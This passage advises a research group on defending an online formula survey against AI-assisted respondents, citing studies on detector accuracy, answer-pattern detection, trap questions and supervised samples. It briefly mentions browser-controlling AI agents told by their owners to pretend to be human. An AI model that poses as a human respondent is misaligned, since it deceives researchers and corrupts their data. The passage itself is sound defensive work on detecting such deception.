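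The fall from four people to none could be chance, but a request is easy to include. The comprehension result is surprising because all the chatbots Xu and Malkin tried answered the question correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that people used AI for the open questions and clicked through the multiple-choice ones carelessly. A formula survey can't assume the same behavior, because its multiple-choice questions are the difficult part.

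Xu and Malkin also ran their survey with AI agents that control a web browser. The agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people, so the group should ask respondents directly whether they are AI. This won't detect an agent whose owner has told it to pretend to be human.

AI-text detectors are little use for multiple-choice answers, and they struggle even with prose. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had AI agents imitate individual respondents across whole surveys, and existing detectors did little better than chance. Looking at all of a respondent's answers together worked better, because the agents wrote answers of more uniform length and skipped fewer questions than people did. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of real people, this method caught 28% of the agents, compared with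 12% for the best existing detectors. The method needs several open-ended questions and a few answers known to come from people.

A better defence for a formula survey may be a question that people should get wrong. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* mentions questions that a language model can answer easily but most people can't. The survey could include a formula with too many steps to finish in the time allowed, even with the calculator on the page. Anyone might guess one answer correctly, but someone who types the exact answers to two or three such questions has almost certainly had help.

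The group should register how it will handle suspicious answers before it sees any. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had noticed answers written by language models. Of these 44, 57% had excluded such answers and 14% had included them without special treatment. Excluding suspicious answers removes some honest people, while including them keeps the cheats in the data. If the formulas' ranking is the same with and without the flagged respondents, the group doesn't need to know exactly who cheated.

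The group can also test some respondents under supervision, in a room or on a video call. If online respondents match the supervised ones on easy formulas but do much better on the hardest formulas, outside help is a likely reason, and the group should estimate difficulty from the supervised sample.
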